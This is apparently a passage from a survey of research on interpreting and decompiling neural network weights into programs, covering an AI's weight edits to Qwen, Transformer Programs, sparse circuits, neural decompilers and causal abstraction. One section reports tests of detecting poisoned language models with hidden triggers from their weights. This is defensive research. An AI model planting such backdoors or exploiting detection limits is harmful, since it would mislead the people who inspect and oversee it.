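The post's best-known result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often gets stuck repeating itself. Astra traced the repetition to a single direction that the MLPs of two layers write into the residual stream, and subtracted this direction from 131,072 weights (0.016% of the total). Accuracy on 500 maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%.

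Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, calls the original post's presentation misleading because it describes the Qwen repair alongside networks that Astra read without any tools. To repair Qwen, Astra wrote Python code and ran the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. By Honnibal's count, Astra worked from raw weights alone in only three experiments, all on networks with at most 172,000 weights. He thinks a human machine-learning engineer could do this kind of repair, although models from a year or two earlier would have failed at it.

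The edit also removed an obstacle rather than teaching the model any mathematics. Maier reports that the same approach didn't help Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely loops. Its accuracy went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues ran the Qwen experiment once for each number of practice batches, and accuracy didn't improve steadily with more batches. With 25, it reached only 14.1%. Curtis Pyke, a critic whom Goworek and colleagues cite, found that Qwen's gain shrinks sharply with different token-sampling settings.

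Maier nonetheless praises the post for releasing complete logs. He accepts that Astra can turn an algorithm into weights, but he distinguishes this from understanding weights that training produced.

### Reading networks that training produced

To test that second ability, Takehi and colleagues trained networks on small versions of Breakout, Pong, Freeway and Pac-Man and showed Astra each network's 17,253 weights. Astra named all four games. In the replication by Goworek and colleagues, Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the game in all 12 attempts. Shuffling the weights reduced both models' accuracy to chance, so they were using the weights rather than guessing a likely game.

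Most of the information comes from the first layer. Each input corresponds to one square and one labelled kind of object, such as "agent" or "obstacle". Training does not adjust the weights of an input that is never active, so they stay small. The sizes of the first-layer weights therefore roughly map where each kind of object appeared. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, drew these maps with three lines of Python and argued that a person could recognise most of the games from them. In Breakout, for example, the player's squares form a line along the bottom.

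A much smaller model can sometimes do the same. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reported success with an openly available model run on a laptop. Goworek and colleagues found it less reliable. It gave 50 correct answers out of 132, compared with 17 out of 116 on shuffled weights.

Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three less familiar games and asked Astra about each one three times. It recovered the layout every time but mostly missed the rules:

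| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole | The nine holes, some of them dangerous, and the game's name | Standing still is what whacks a mole |
| An asteroid falls onto a spaceship that shoots at it | The goal on the bottom row and the moving hazards | The spaceship fires the hazards |
| A shooter on the middle row fires up and down | In one run of three, that "up" and "down" shoot | Missed shots wrap around the screen and can hit the player |

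In the successful run on the shooter game, Astra inferred that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the player, because both have strong weights but the player never leaves the middle row. It gave its answer 64% confidence. For the asteroid game, it answered "Frogger" all three times, although it described the layout almost exactly.

### Looking for poisoned models

The post suggested that a language model could inspect another model for hidden problems without running it. Goworek and colleagues tested this on poisoned language models, whose training data included planted examples that make a model misbehave whenever its input contains a particular trigger. They told Astra that one of two models was poisoned. Astra could read the weights as text but couldn't run any code.

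| Test | Astra's correct choices | Expected by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 5 |
| Small language model poisoned in extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 5 |
| Malicious adapter paired with a harmless one | 23 of 32 | 16 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger paired with a harmless one | 13 of 32, or 17 of 32 with more reasoning | 16 |

Guessing would get at least 7 of 10 choices right about 17% of the time, so that result is weak evidence. It would get at least 23 of 32 right only about 1% of the time, but these 32 choices reused four adapters, two of them malicious.

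Astra never identified a trigger or described the harmful behaviour, even when it chose the right model. In all ten runs of the easiest test, it based its choice on a few rare tokens whose weights had changed during training in one model but not in the other. It took these tokens for the trigger, but Goworek and colleagues think they were probably a by-product of the harmful behaviour. The test also gave Astra a clean model for comparison and the knowledge that exactly one of the two was poisoned, but a real inspector would often have neither.

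## Networks trained so that they can be read as programs

The Breakout networks that agents turned back into Python were easy cases, because a language model had written them to follow a simple strategy. Ordinary training doesn't produce networks like that. Some researchers therefore restrict a network during training so that it still learns from examples but can be converted directly into a program.

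In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) built on RASP and Tracr but used gradient descent to learn the program. They call the resulting networks Transformer Programs.

### How a Transformer Program works

The residual stream holds named variables, starting with the token and its position. As in Tracr, each variable is one-hot encoded in its own entries, so every attention head or MLP writes its result to new entries.

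A head reads three variables, as its query, key and value. Its table pairs each value of the query variable with one value of the key variable, such as "position 5" with "position 4". The head finds the nearest position whose key variable has the paired value and copies the value variable from there. If no position matches, it copies from the start marker.

Another kind of head counts matching positions instead of copying a value, as RASP's `selector_width` does. Each MLP reads two variables and works as a lookup table. Finally, a classifier scores every possible answer by adding up learned weights for the variables, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score.

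A choice such as which variable a head reads is discrete, so during training the network uses a weighted mixture of the options. To set the weights, it adds random noise to the options' scores, divides them by a number called the temperature, and applies softmax. Without the noise, two options that score 1 and 0 would get weights of 58% and 42% at a temperature of 3, while at 0.01 the first would get practically 100%. Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 during training, then kept only the most likely option for each choice. A fixed procedure turns each head's table into a Python function made of `if` statements, and each MLP into a lookup function.

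One small program learned to complete sequences of letters and numbers. If the last letter has appeared before, the program should output the number that followed it, and otherwise it should output "unknown". The program has two heads in successive layers. Given "a 1 b 2 a", they produce the following:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | a |
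| Head 1 copies the previous token | start | start | a | 1 | b | 2 |
| Head 2 copies the token that followed the same letter | start | start | start | start | start | 1 |

At position 5, the second head looks for a position where the first head wrote "a". It finds position 2 and copies the token there, 1, which is the correct answer. The "b" at position 3 has no earlier match, so the head reads the start marker, which the classifier can treat as "unknown". The program got every test example right, although its code mistakenly makes position 9 copy from position 0 instead of position 8. The mistake is harmless because sequences end at position 9, so no later position uses the copy.

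### Accuracy and the gap to ordinary transformers

Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on the tasks from the original RASP paper, mostly with inputs of at most eight tokens, and reported the share of output tokens that were correct. In the preprint *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained new programs on the same tasks and counted an answer as correct only if every token was right. Both studies report the best program from many training runs.

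| Task | Correct tokens (Friedman) | Correct whole answers (Lee) | Lines of Python (Friedman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each token | 100% | 100% | 160 |
| Sort | 99.8% | 100% | 635 |
| Reverse | 99.8% | 99.8% | 713 |
| Check brackets, one kind | 99.3% | 98.6% | 892 |
| Check brackets, two kinds | 99.1% | 95.8% | 733 |
| Count tokens that are equally frequent | 98.4% | 97.5% | 423 |
| List tokens from most to least frequent | 75.7% | 16.5% | 666 |

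The line counts include some library code and were taken after automatic shortening, which cut one bracket program from 9,975 lines to 892. Even after shortening, the learned program for reversal has 713 lines, while the RASP program has two.

Ordinary transformers did better on most of these tasks, and the gap widened as the tasks got harder. When Friedman and colleagues raised both the maximum length and the vocabulary size from 8 to 16, the accuracy gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest case. On real text the two were closer. In labelling the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, a Transformer Program had an F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false alarms, of 76.1, against 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. The programs also roughly matched ordinary transformers on three of four text-classification tasks, but counting words did nearly as well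 on those three.

Training is one source of the gap because, as with ALTA, it can miss a good solution that exists. Friedman and colleagues knew of a Transformer Program that reverses strings of any length, but training from random weights reached only about 24% accuracy on strings of up to 16 tokens. When they set the heads' choices and the MLP's inputs by hand and trained the rest, accuracy reached 99.9% in two of three runs. When they let training choose the second head's input variables, accuracy fell to between 14% and 20%.

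Making the choices discrete can also destroy a solution. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs on adding one- or two-digit numbers, the network got 90.5% of sums right while it was still mixing options, but the program they extracted at that moment got 14.2% right. By the end of training, when the temperature was low, the network's accuracy had fallen to 56.1%.

### Later designs with discrete choices

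*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) extended the framework to improve performance while keeping the programs interpretable. One change gradually replaces softmax with sparsemax, which can give an option a share of exactly zero. For scores of 1 and 0, softmax gives shares of 0.73 and 0.27, while sparsemax gives 1 and 0. The network can therefore explore several options early in training and commit to single ones later.

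Lee and colleagues tested several of these changes together on ranking tokens by frequency. Average token accuracy over five runs fell from 81.8% to 65.0%. They tested only one task and used their own implementation, so the changes may still help on other tasks or in other implementations.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) also switched to sparsemax, in a design called the Discrete Transformer. Its residual stream holds plain numbers. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP combines two numbers into one. After training, Zhang and colleagues check whether each head follows a simple pattern, such as "copy from the previous position" or "copy the largest of the last few values". For each MLP, they use symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits its inputs and outputs.

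In one task, the network must output 1 if the current bit x differs from the previous bit p, and 0 otherwise. The extracted program first computes

v = 3.57 × (p − 0.41) × (x − 0.41) − 0.61

and then outputs −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17p. The published coefficients are rounded, so the results are slightly off:

| Current bit x | Previous bit p | Program's output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0 |
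| 0 | 1 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.014 | 0 |

Few readers would recognise the task from these two formulas. Algebra software expanded the brackets and tidied the coefficients to give x + p − 2xp, which is easy to check by hand. The conversion to Python is therefore only part of making the result readable.

The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, and had small errors on five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object. They failed badly on two tasks, with accuracies of 67% and 2%. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules the formula search could not express, and they trained on sequences of only ten items.

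Larger networks produced longer programs because several heads learned to do the same thing. With four layers, the program for adding the last two numbers had 78 lines. A penalty on the output weights during training cut it to 22 lines, and the error stayed low.

The design also determines which algorithm the network learns. The network normally uses an MLP to compute the larger of the last two numbers. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, an attention head learned to copy the larger number directly.

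### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used a looser restriction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The components still handle continuous numbers, but each connects to only a few others, so a person can follow the connections.

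Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model severely harmed performance on its task, so the model was relying on that circuit.

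One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. It has 12 components and nine connections. Suppose the model has read `("hello` and must now close the string:

1. At the token `("`, one unit in the first MLP turns on because the token opens a string. A second unit gives a positive number because the quote is double. For a single quote it would be negative.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit as its key. The last position therefore attends to `("` and copies the second unit's positive number.
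3. The positive number makes a double quote the more likely next token.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In an early test, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with learned translations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the quote type and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quote.

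### How well people can understand the results

Friedman and colleagues used worked examples and a demonstration in a standard debugger to support their claim that the programs are easy to interpret, but they conceded that the programs "can still be complicated and non-intuitive". In a sorting program of about 300 lines, one head looks for a 1 from the first and second positions and for a 4 from positions three to six. If it finds the digit, it raises the score for writing that digit at the position it is looking from. This rule is understandable on its own but doesn't sort the list. The sorted output comes from many such rules, whose effects the classifier adds up using weights that aren't included in the line count.

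Lee and colleagues showed how hard this sum is to follow in a program that lists tokens from most to least frequent. For the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the program gave 4, 4, 1. One head correctly counted four 4s. The classifier then multiplied this count by a different learned weight for each possible answer. At the second place in the list, the scores were:

| Contribution | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
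|---|---|---|
| Everything except the count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, the correct answer would have been narrowly ahead of 4. Lee and colleagues could explain this error exactly because they had the code. But the program has 96 heads and MLPs and 2,145 lines, and they didn't work out how it ranks tokens in general.

Having the code was more useful for a simpler program that counts how often each token occurs. The program got every sampled test input right but answered 6 when given seven 4s. The code showed that it had counted the seven 4s correctly, but 7 was not among the classifier's possible answers because it had never come up in training. Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts and retrained the network five times. All five retrained networks were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs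 of up to seven tokens from a vocabulary of six.

Testing every input amounts to a proof for that small domain, and nobody has to understand the program. But this soon becomes impractical as the domain grows, and automated proof tools are limited too. For another counting program, a logic solver took about 100 minutes to check all inputs of six tokens plus a start marker. With one more token, it hadn't finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues ran the program on all 279,936 inputs instead.

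Gao and colleagues measured readability by the number of connections in a circuit, which they call only a proxy. They spent about a researcher-day studying each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and used what they learned to predict mistakes. One circuit determines whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, much as RASP programs do to count, but it never corrects for the number of tokens, so two opening brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among 10.

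This suggested that the model would wrongly write only one closing bracket after a long nested list, and it did. An extra opening bracket in a comment before an ordinary list made it write two when one was needed. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. Correct predictions on new inputs are better evidence that researchers understand a model than a small circuit is, although Gao and colleagues made such predictions for only a few behaviours.

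A circuit also describes its components only on one task. The quote circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (preprint, July 2026) therefore tries to explain single weights instead of finding circuits for chosen tasks. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

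## Recovering programs from ordinarily trained transformers

The designs in the previous section keep a network readable by restricting how it trains. Most transformers train without those restrictions, so anyone who wants a program has to recover it afterwards from dense, unlabelled weights. The first attempts to automate this recovery started with the easier problem of decompiling transformers that Tracr had compiled.

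### Training a network to undo Tracr

Tracr can compile any number of random RASP programs into weights, and the resulting pairs of programs and weights can be used to train a second network to translate weights back into code. Baker (2023) tried this in *Inverse Tracr*, a master's thesis at the University of Cambridge. Baker points out that a fixed procedure could also reverse Tracr, but it would work only on Tracr's own output, whereas a trained decompiler might extend to other networks.

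Baker's decompiler predicted up to 73% of program tokens correctly. A token here is one element of a program, such as the name of an operation, so the share of entirely correct programs could be much lower. If each token independently had a 73% chance of being correct, a 20-token program would be entirely correct only about 0.2% of the time.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, counted whole programs. They trained a decompiler on about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and tested it on 1,000 new ones. In one test, the decompiler predicted each token after receiving the correct earlier tokens. In the other, it wrote the whole program by itself:

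| Share of test programs | Given the correct earlier tokens | Writing the whole program |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| Runs without a compilation error | 60% | 91% |
| Computes the same function as the original | 41% | 73% |

The decompiler did better by itself on the last two measures, probably because it could keep its later lines consistent with its earlier choices. Some recovered programs differ from the original only in ways that never affect the output. For example, one original took the absolute value of a count, while the recovered version replaced negative numbers with 0. A count is never negative, so the two always agree.

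The 73% may still overstate how well the decompiler works. In a sample of 10,000 generated programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 inputs, so many test programs probably computed functions that the decompiler had already seen in training.

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to produce RASP code from the weights Tracr generates, according to Bau Lab's page *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*.

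Compiled weights are easier to decompile than trained weights because they are mostly zeros and have separate entries for each variable. Thurnherr and Riesen name this difference as a limitation, and add that their decompiler has about 1,000 times as many weights as the networks it can decompile. They also say that a person can need several minutes to work out what even a short recovered program does.

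Baker tried to move toward realistic networks in stages. One set of examples used Tracr's compressed models, and another used networks trained from random weights to copy a compiled model's output at every attention step and MLP. Even the trained networks learn to reproduce a known program's intermediate steps, which ordinary training doesn't require.

### Python from small recurrent networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extracted programs from recurrent networks trained only on examples. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their method, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that gets every test example right. It then groups the hidden states into clusters, labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers, and searches for short formulas that turn one label into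 the next.

For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters. MIPS labelled them with two bits, which turned out to be the output digit and the carry. The extracted Python adds the two input digits and the carry, outputs 1 if the sum is odd, and carries 1 if the sum is more than 1. It reads the lowest digit first, so 3 + 1 looks like this:

| Step | Digit of 3 | Digit of 1 | Carry from the last step | Output digit | New carry |
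|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output, again starting from the lowest digit, is 0, 0, 1, which is 4. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that the program adds binary numbers of any length correctly. The proof covers the code but not the network it came from.

Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so a decompiler also has to remove the arbitrary details that result from training. When the task was to sum the last five numbers, MIPS without its simplification step produced a program with constants such as 198 and 483. With that step, it produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them.

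MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, counting only programs that were 100% accurate. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped every task that the networks failed to learn perfectly, so the 30 failures happened during extraction. They describe two main causes. Sometimes noise put a few wrong numbers in the table of hidden states, and no simple formula fit the table. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number, the network stored information as continuous quantities instead of discrete values. Michaud and colleagues left transformers to future work.

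### Rewriting a transformer exactly

In their 2026 study of decompiling, Huang and colleagues worked with small transformers trained in the ordinary way. Their method starts from the network's own arithmetic, so it needs no second network and no examples of known programs. Their language, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), keeps RASP's basic operations, but its selectors hold scores of any size, which softmax turns into shares of attention, as in a real transformer.

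The first step of their pipeline rewrites the whole transformer as a D-RASP program. Before the first layer, the vector at each position is the sum of a token part *t* and a position part *p*. The attention score between reading position i and source position j comes from multiplying these sums by a matrix M, which combines the query and key weights:

(tᵢ + pᵢ) M (tⱼ + pⱼ) = tᵢMtⱼ + tᵢMpⱼ + pᵢMtⱼ + pᵢMpⱼ

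Each of the four terms depends on only two labels. The first depends on which token is at i and which is at j, so a table with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary can hold all its values. The program has one `select` line per table. With a vocabulary of 26 letters, the first table is 26 × 26, whether the residual stream has 16 entries or 256. People usually can't interpret the entries of a residual stream, but the rows and columns of these tables are tokens and positions.

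The head's output also splits into a weighted average of the tokens it reads and a weighted average of their positions, which the program keeps as separate variables. An element-wise operation represents the MLP, and a final set of tables, in lines called `project`, converts each variable into scores for the next token. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program.

This expansion requires each step to turn a sum of parts into a sum of separate parts. Layer normalisation doesn't do this, because it divides each vector by a number that depends on all the parts together. Huang and colleagues replace that number with a constant. They prove that if the replacement changes nothing, the program computes exactly the same function as the transformer. In real networks the replacement does change the output, so they adjust the constants to keep the outputs close and then measure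 the difference. They cite earlier work in which language models, after some extra training, lost little performance from a similar change.

The exact program for a transformer with four layers and four heads per layer has 16,201,616 lines, which is far too long to read. Each head makes a new version of every existing variable, so the first layer's four heads turn the original two variables into 10. Splitting the MLP into one piece per variable doubles this to 20. Each further layer also multiplies the number by 10, so the fourth layer starts with 2,000 variables. Each of its heads needs a line for every pair of variables, which comes to 4 million lines.

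### Cutting the program down

The second step is to find a small part of this program that can reproduce the transformer's behaviour. Huang and colleagues give each connection in the network an adjustable gate. Closing a gate replaces the connection's signal with a constant, so the connection no longer carries information about the input. Training then adjusts the gates and constants together. It penalises both differences from the original transformer's predictions and the number of open gates, so connections close if the predictions don't need them.

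To avoid writing out all 16 million lines, they first prune whole connections between heads and MLPs, each of which corresponds to many lines, and expand only the connections that remain. They then prune single paths through the layers, and finally the `select` lines for each pair of variables.

Next, the pipeline tests whether named operations from a small library can replace the learned tables. For example, one operation attends to positions with a matching value, and another attends to the previous position. For MLPs, the library includes functions such as "keep only the largest entry". The pipeline accepts a named operation only if the program still agrees closely enough with the network. If nothing in the library fits, a person has to read the learned table or examine sample inputs and outputs of the MLP.

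Huang and colleagues measured agreement by match accuracy, the share of tested inputs on which the program and the transformer give the same answer at every position scored during training. They repeated the pruning with different penalties on length. They counted a transformer as decompiled if any resulting program reached 90% match accuracy, and then took the shortest such program.

### A program for copying a string

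One of the networks had two layers with one head each. It had learned to copy a string in which no token appears twice. Without the special treatment of marker tokens, the core of the extracted program is:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k == q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k == q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
```

Here `q` is the variable at the reading position and `k` the one at the source position. The first two lines store the previous token at every position. The last two find the position whose previous token equals the current token, and copy the token there. Suppose the input is a start marker, the numbers 14, 23 and 6, and a separator. The network then has to write the three numbers again, followed by an end marker:

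| Position | Token | Previous token (`a1`) | Position that `s2` selects | Next token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | start marker | | |
| 2 | 23 | 14 | | |
| 3 | 6 | 23 | | |
| 4 | separator | 6 | 1, by a special rule | 14 |
| 5 | 14 | separator | 2 | 23 |
| 6 | 23 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 23 | 4 | end marker |

At position 5 the current token is 14. Position 2 is the one that follows a 14, so the program copies the 23 from there. At position 7, the selected position holds only the separator. No number gets a high score, so the program outputs the end marker, which a constant favours.

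Zhou and colleagues had proposed this method, which works only if no token repeats, in a RASP-L program they wrote by hand. Here the pipeline recovered it from trained weights, with every operation named.

### Other extracted programs

For the most frequent letter in a string, the program has three lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp == out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
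```

The empty selector spreads attention evenly, so `a1` holds each letter's share of the input. For "a b a", the shares are 2/3 for "a" and 1/3 for "b", excluding the markers, and the program outputs "a". Huang and colleagues extracted this program from a one-layer network, whose full translation has 56 lines, and from the four-layer network, whose full translation has 16,201,616 lines.

A program for brackets nested at most four deep uses the same even average to predict which symbols may come next. After a start marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share equals that of one symbol. Openings exceed closings by 1/4, or one bracket, which is below the limit of four, so another opening bracket is allowed. A closing bracket is also allowed, but the string can't end until the opening and closing shares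 are equal.

Short programs can still contain a lot to read. The sorting program has only five lines, and in it each number attends mostly to the smallest number larger than itself. In the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the 9 attends mostly to the 10. But this attention comes from a learned table with about 150 rows and columns, and an MLP that matched nothing in the library cleans up the result. Across all the published programs, the library replaced only 34% of the `select` tables, 30% of the `project` tables and 19% of the MLPs.

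### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and measured how well they worked on inputs of up to 150. They also ran the decompiler on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so a program had to match the network beyond the training lengths. If transformers that generalise to longer inputs do so because they have learned short RASP programs, as the length-generalisation conjecture suggests, those transformers should be the ones that decompile. For each task, they kept the network that generalised best:

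| Kind of task | Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Of those, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of those, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting | 11 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

No network generalised on three of the algorithmic tasks: parity, addition and copying a string with repeats. The length-generalisation theory discussed earlier predicts these failures.

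Generalisation and decompilation matched less closely when Huang and colleagues trained ten networks per algorithmic task, changing only the random seed. All ten networks that copied strings without repeated pairs generalised, but only seven could be decompiled. On a task of finding the more common bit in each of three interleaved strings, none of the ten generalised, yet two could be decompiled. Decompiling also depended on when training stopped. The pipeline couldn't decompile one checkpoint of the copying network, which was 99.9% accurate on the training lengths and 81% accurate on the longest inputs, but it could decompile the finished network.

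A program can meet the 90% threshold and still differ from its network on some inputs. Match accuracy averaged 95% across the decompiled networks, but some of the published programs fall below the threshold. Swapping in named operations lowered match accuracy from 92% to 80% for one network trained on the interleaved task and from 94% to 86% for one trained to count. A proof about such a program would establish little about the network, since the two may differ on as many as one input in five.

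### What the failures mean

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks rather than to their method. A network that fails on longer inputs may rely on a tangle of heuristics, in which case there is no short program to find. Some evidence supports this explanation. When they kept the original layer normalisation and only pruned connections, most of the networks that their method had failed to decompile still needed a large share of their connections.

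Alternatively, a network may run a short program that the method misses. Huang and colleagues accept that this can happen if layer normalisation can't be replaced with a constant or an MLP can't be split, but they think it is uncommon. Their results on formal languages suggest otherwise. The pipeline failed on five of the 14 networks that generalised, each time because of layer normalisation. It succeeded for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for depth 3. Changing the limit in the depth-4 program would let it handle depth 3, so a short program for the task surely exists. The depth-3 network may compute the answer differently, but it seems equally likely that it does something similar and uses layer normalisation in a way that D-RASP can't express.

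One of the five failures does fit the theory, because its language is a version of the on-off switch, which C-RASP cannot recognise. Huang and colleagues proved that a restricted form of D-RASP, with rounded numbers and no position variable, can compute exactly what C-RASP can. The network still scored 100% at every length they tested, which they think may be because they didn't design especially hard test strings.

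They also checked whether inputs beyond the training lengths were causing the failures, since a network's behaviour there can be erratic. They took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on the training lengths but failed on longer inputs, and required the program to match them only up to length 50. Three of the six then decompiled. These three apparently had a short program for the inputs they had learned, although it didn't explain why they failed on longer ones. For the other three, match accuracy stayed near zero once layer normalisation was replaced, so this method can fail to recover a program even from a network that is reliable on familiar inputs.

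All of these transformers were small, with at most four layers and 256 entries per position, and each learned a single artificial task. They also used GPT-2's learned position vectors, which most current language models don't. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model has a short program, because its training data cover so much, including grammar and facts about the world. They find it more plausible that a language model contains short programs for particular tasks. Other researchers have found attention heads in language models, called induction heads, that do what the copying program does, but nobody has yet used the pipeline to extract such a program from one.

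## Testing whether a network runs a given program

Saying that a network runs a program may mean that the two give the same outputs on the tested inputs, that they do so on every input, or that the network also follows the program's steps. Match accuracy, Huang and colleagues' measure for decompiled programs, is evidence about the tested inputs. A proof or a test of every possible input can show that the outputs always agree. Testing whether the network follows the program's steps requires examining its internal computations.

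Two programs can always agree and still work differently. One program in Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, takes four bits and compares two pairs:

1. B1 is 1 if the first two bits are equal and 0 otherwise. B2 does the same for the last two bits.
2. The answer is "yes" if B1 equals B2 and "no" otherwise.

For the input 1 0 1 1, B1 is 0 and B2 is 1, so the answer is "no". Another program could count the 1s and answer "yes" if the count is even. An equal pair contains zero or two 1s, and an unequal pair contains one. The two programs therefore agree on all 16 inputs, even though the counting program never compares the bits in a pair.

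Networks trained on the same task can also use different algorithms. Researchers had found that a network trained on modular arithmetic, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, used an algorithm known as Clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that other algorithms, including one called Pizza, are common in networks trained on this task. Some networks run several copies of an algorithm in parallel.

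### Swapping values between inputs

An interchange intervention tests whether a network follows a program's steps. The tester runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some of its internal values with those the network computes for another input, the source. The tester then makes the corresponding replacement in the program. If the network follows the program's steps, the two should still give the same output.

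Geiger and colleagues built a small network that carries out the two-step program. Its first layer has four units. Units 1 and 2 compute x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, and units 3 and 4 compute x3 − x4 and x4 − x3, with negative results replaced by 0. Units 1 and 2 are both 0 if the first two bits are equal, and otherwise one of them is 1, so together they hold B1. Units 3 and 4 hold B2 in the same way.

Let s be the sum of units 1 and 2, and t the sum of units 3 and 4. The later layers compute

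|s − t| − 0.99(s + t)

and again replace a negative result with 0. An output of 0 means "yes", and a positive output means "no". (A copy of the paper omits the minus sign on the 0.99, but the network gives wrong answers without it.)

| Run | Units 1 and 2 | Units 3 and 4 | Network's output | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1 0 1 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 (no) | no |
| Source, 0 0 0 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 (no) | no |
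| Base with units 1 and 2 from the source | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 (yes) | yes |
| Base with units 3 and 4 from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 (yes) | yes |

In the third row, the program's B1 changes from 0 to 1 and now equals B2, so the program predicts "yes", and the network also outputs "yes". The network outputs "no" for both original inputs, so it can't pass this test by repeating either answer. A network that kept only the number of 1s would fail, because replacing the base's count of 3 with the source's count of 1 would leave the answer at "no".

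There are only 256 pairs of base and source here, so a tester can try them all. For larger networks, testers try a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the program agree. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this number to measure approximate matches.

### Causal abstraction

These tests are based on a theory called causal abstraction, which treats the network and the program as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. A researcher assigns a separate group of network variables to each program variable, along with a rule for translating the group's values into a value of that program variable. Some network variables can stay unassigned. In the example, units 1 and 2 form the group for B1, and the rule is "1 if the two units are equal, otherwise 0". The program is an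 abstraction of the network if changing a group's values, running the network and translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the change and running the program with it.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. For example, one unit might hold B1 + B2 and another B1 − B2, so swapping either unit would disturb both variables. But B1 is half the sum of the two units and B2 is half their difference, so a tester can convert to these coordinates, swap one and convert back. This conversion is linear, because each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. A rotation is a linear conversion that preserves lengths and angles.

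Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier study of a network trained on a version of the two-pair task. The study couldn't match the two-step program to groups of units, but succeeded after rotating the vector of values in a hidden layer. It found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to look for a conversion under which swaps have the effects the program predicts.

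Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a set of allowed conversions. A network implements a program if the program is an abstraction of the network after one of these conversions. The more conversions we allow, the easier it is for a network to qualify.

### When a mapping proves too little

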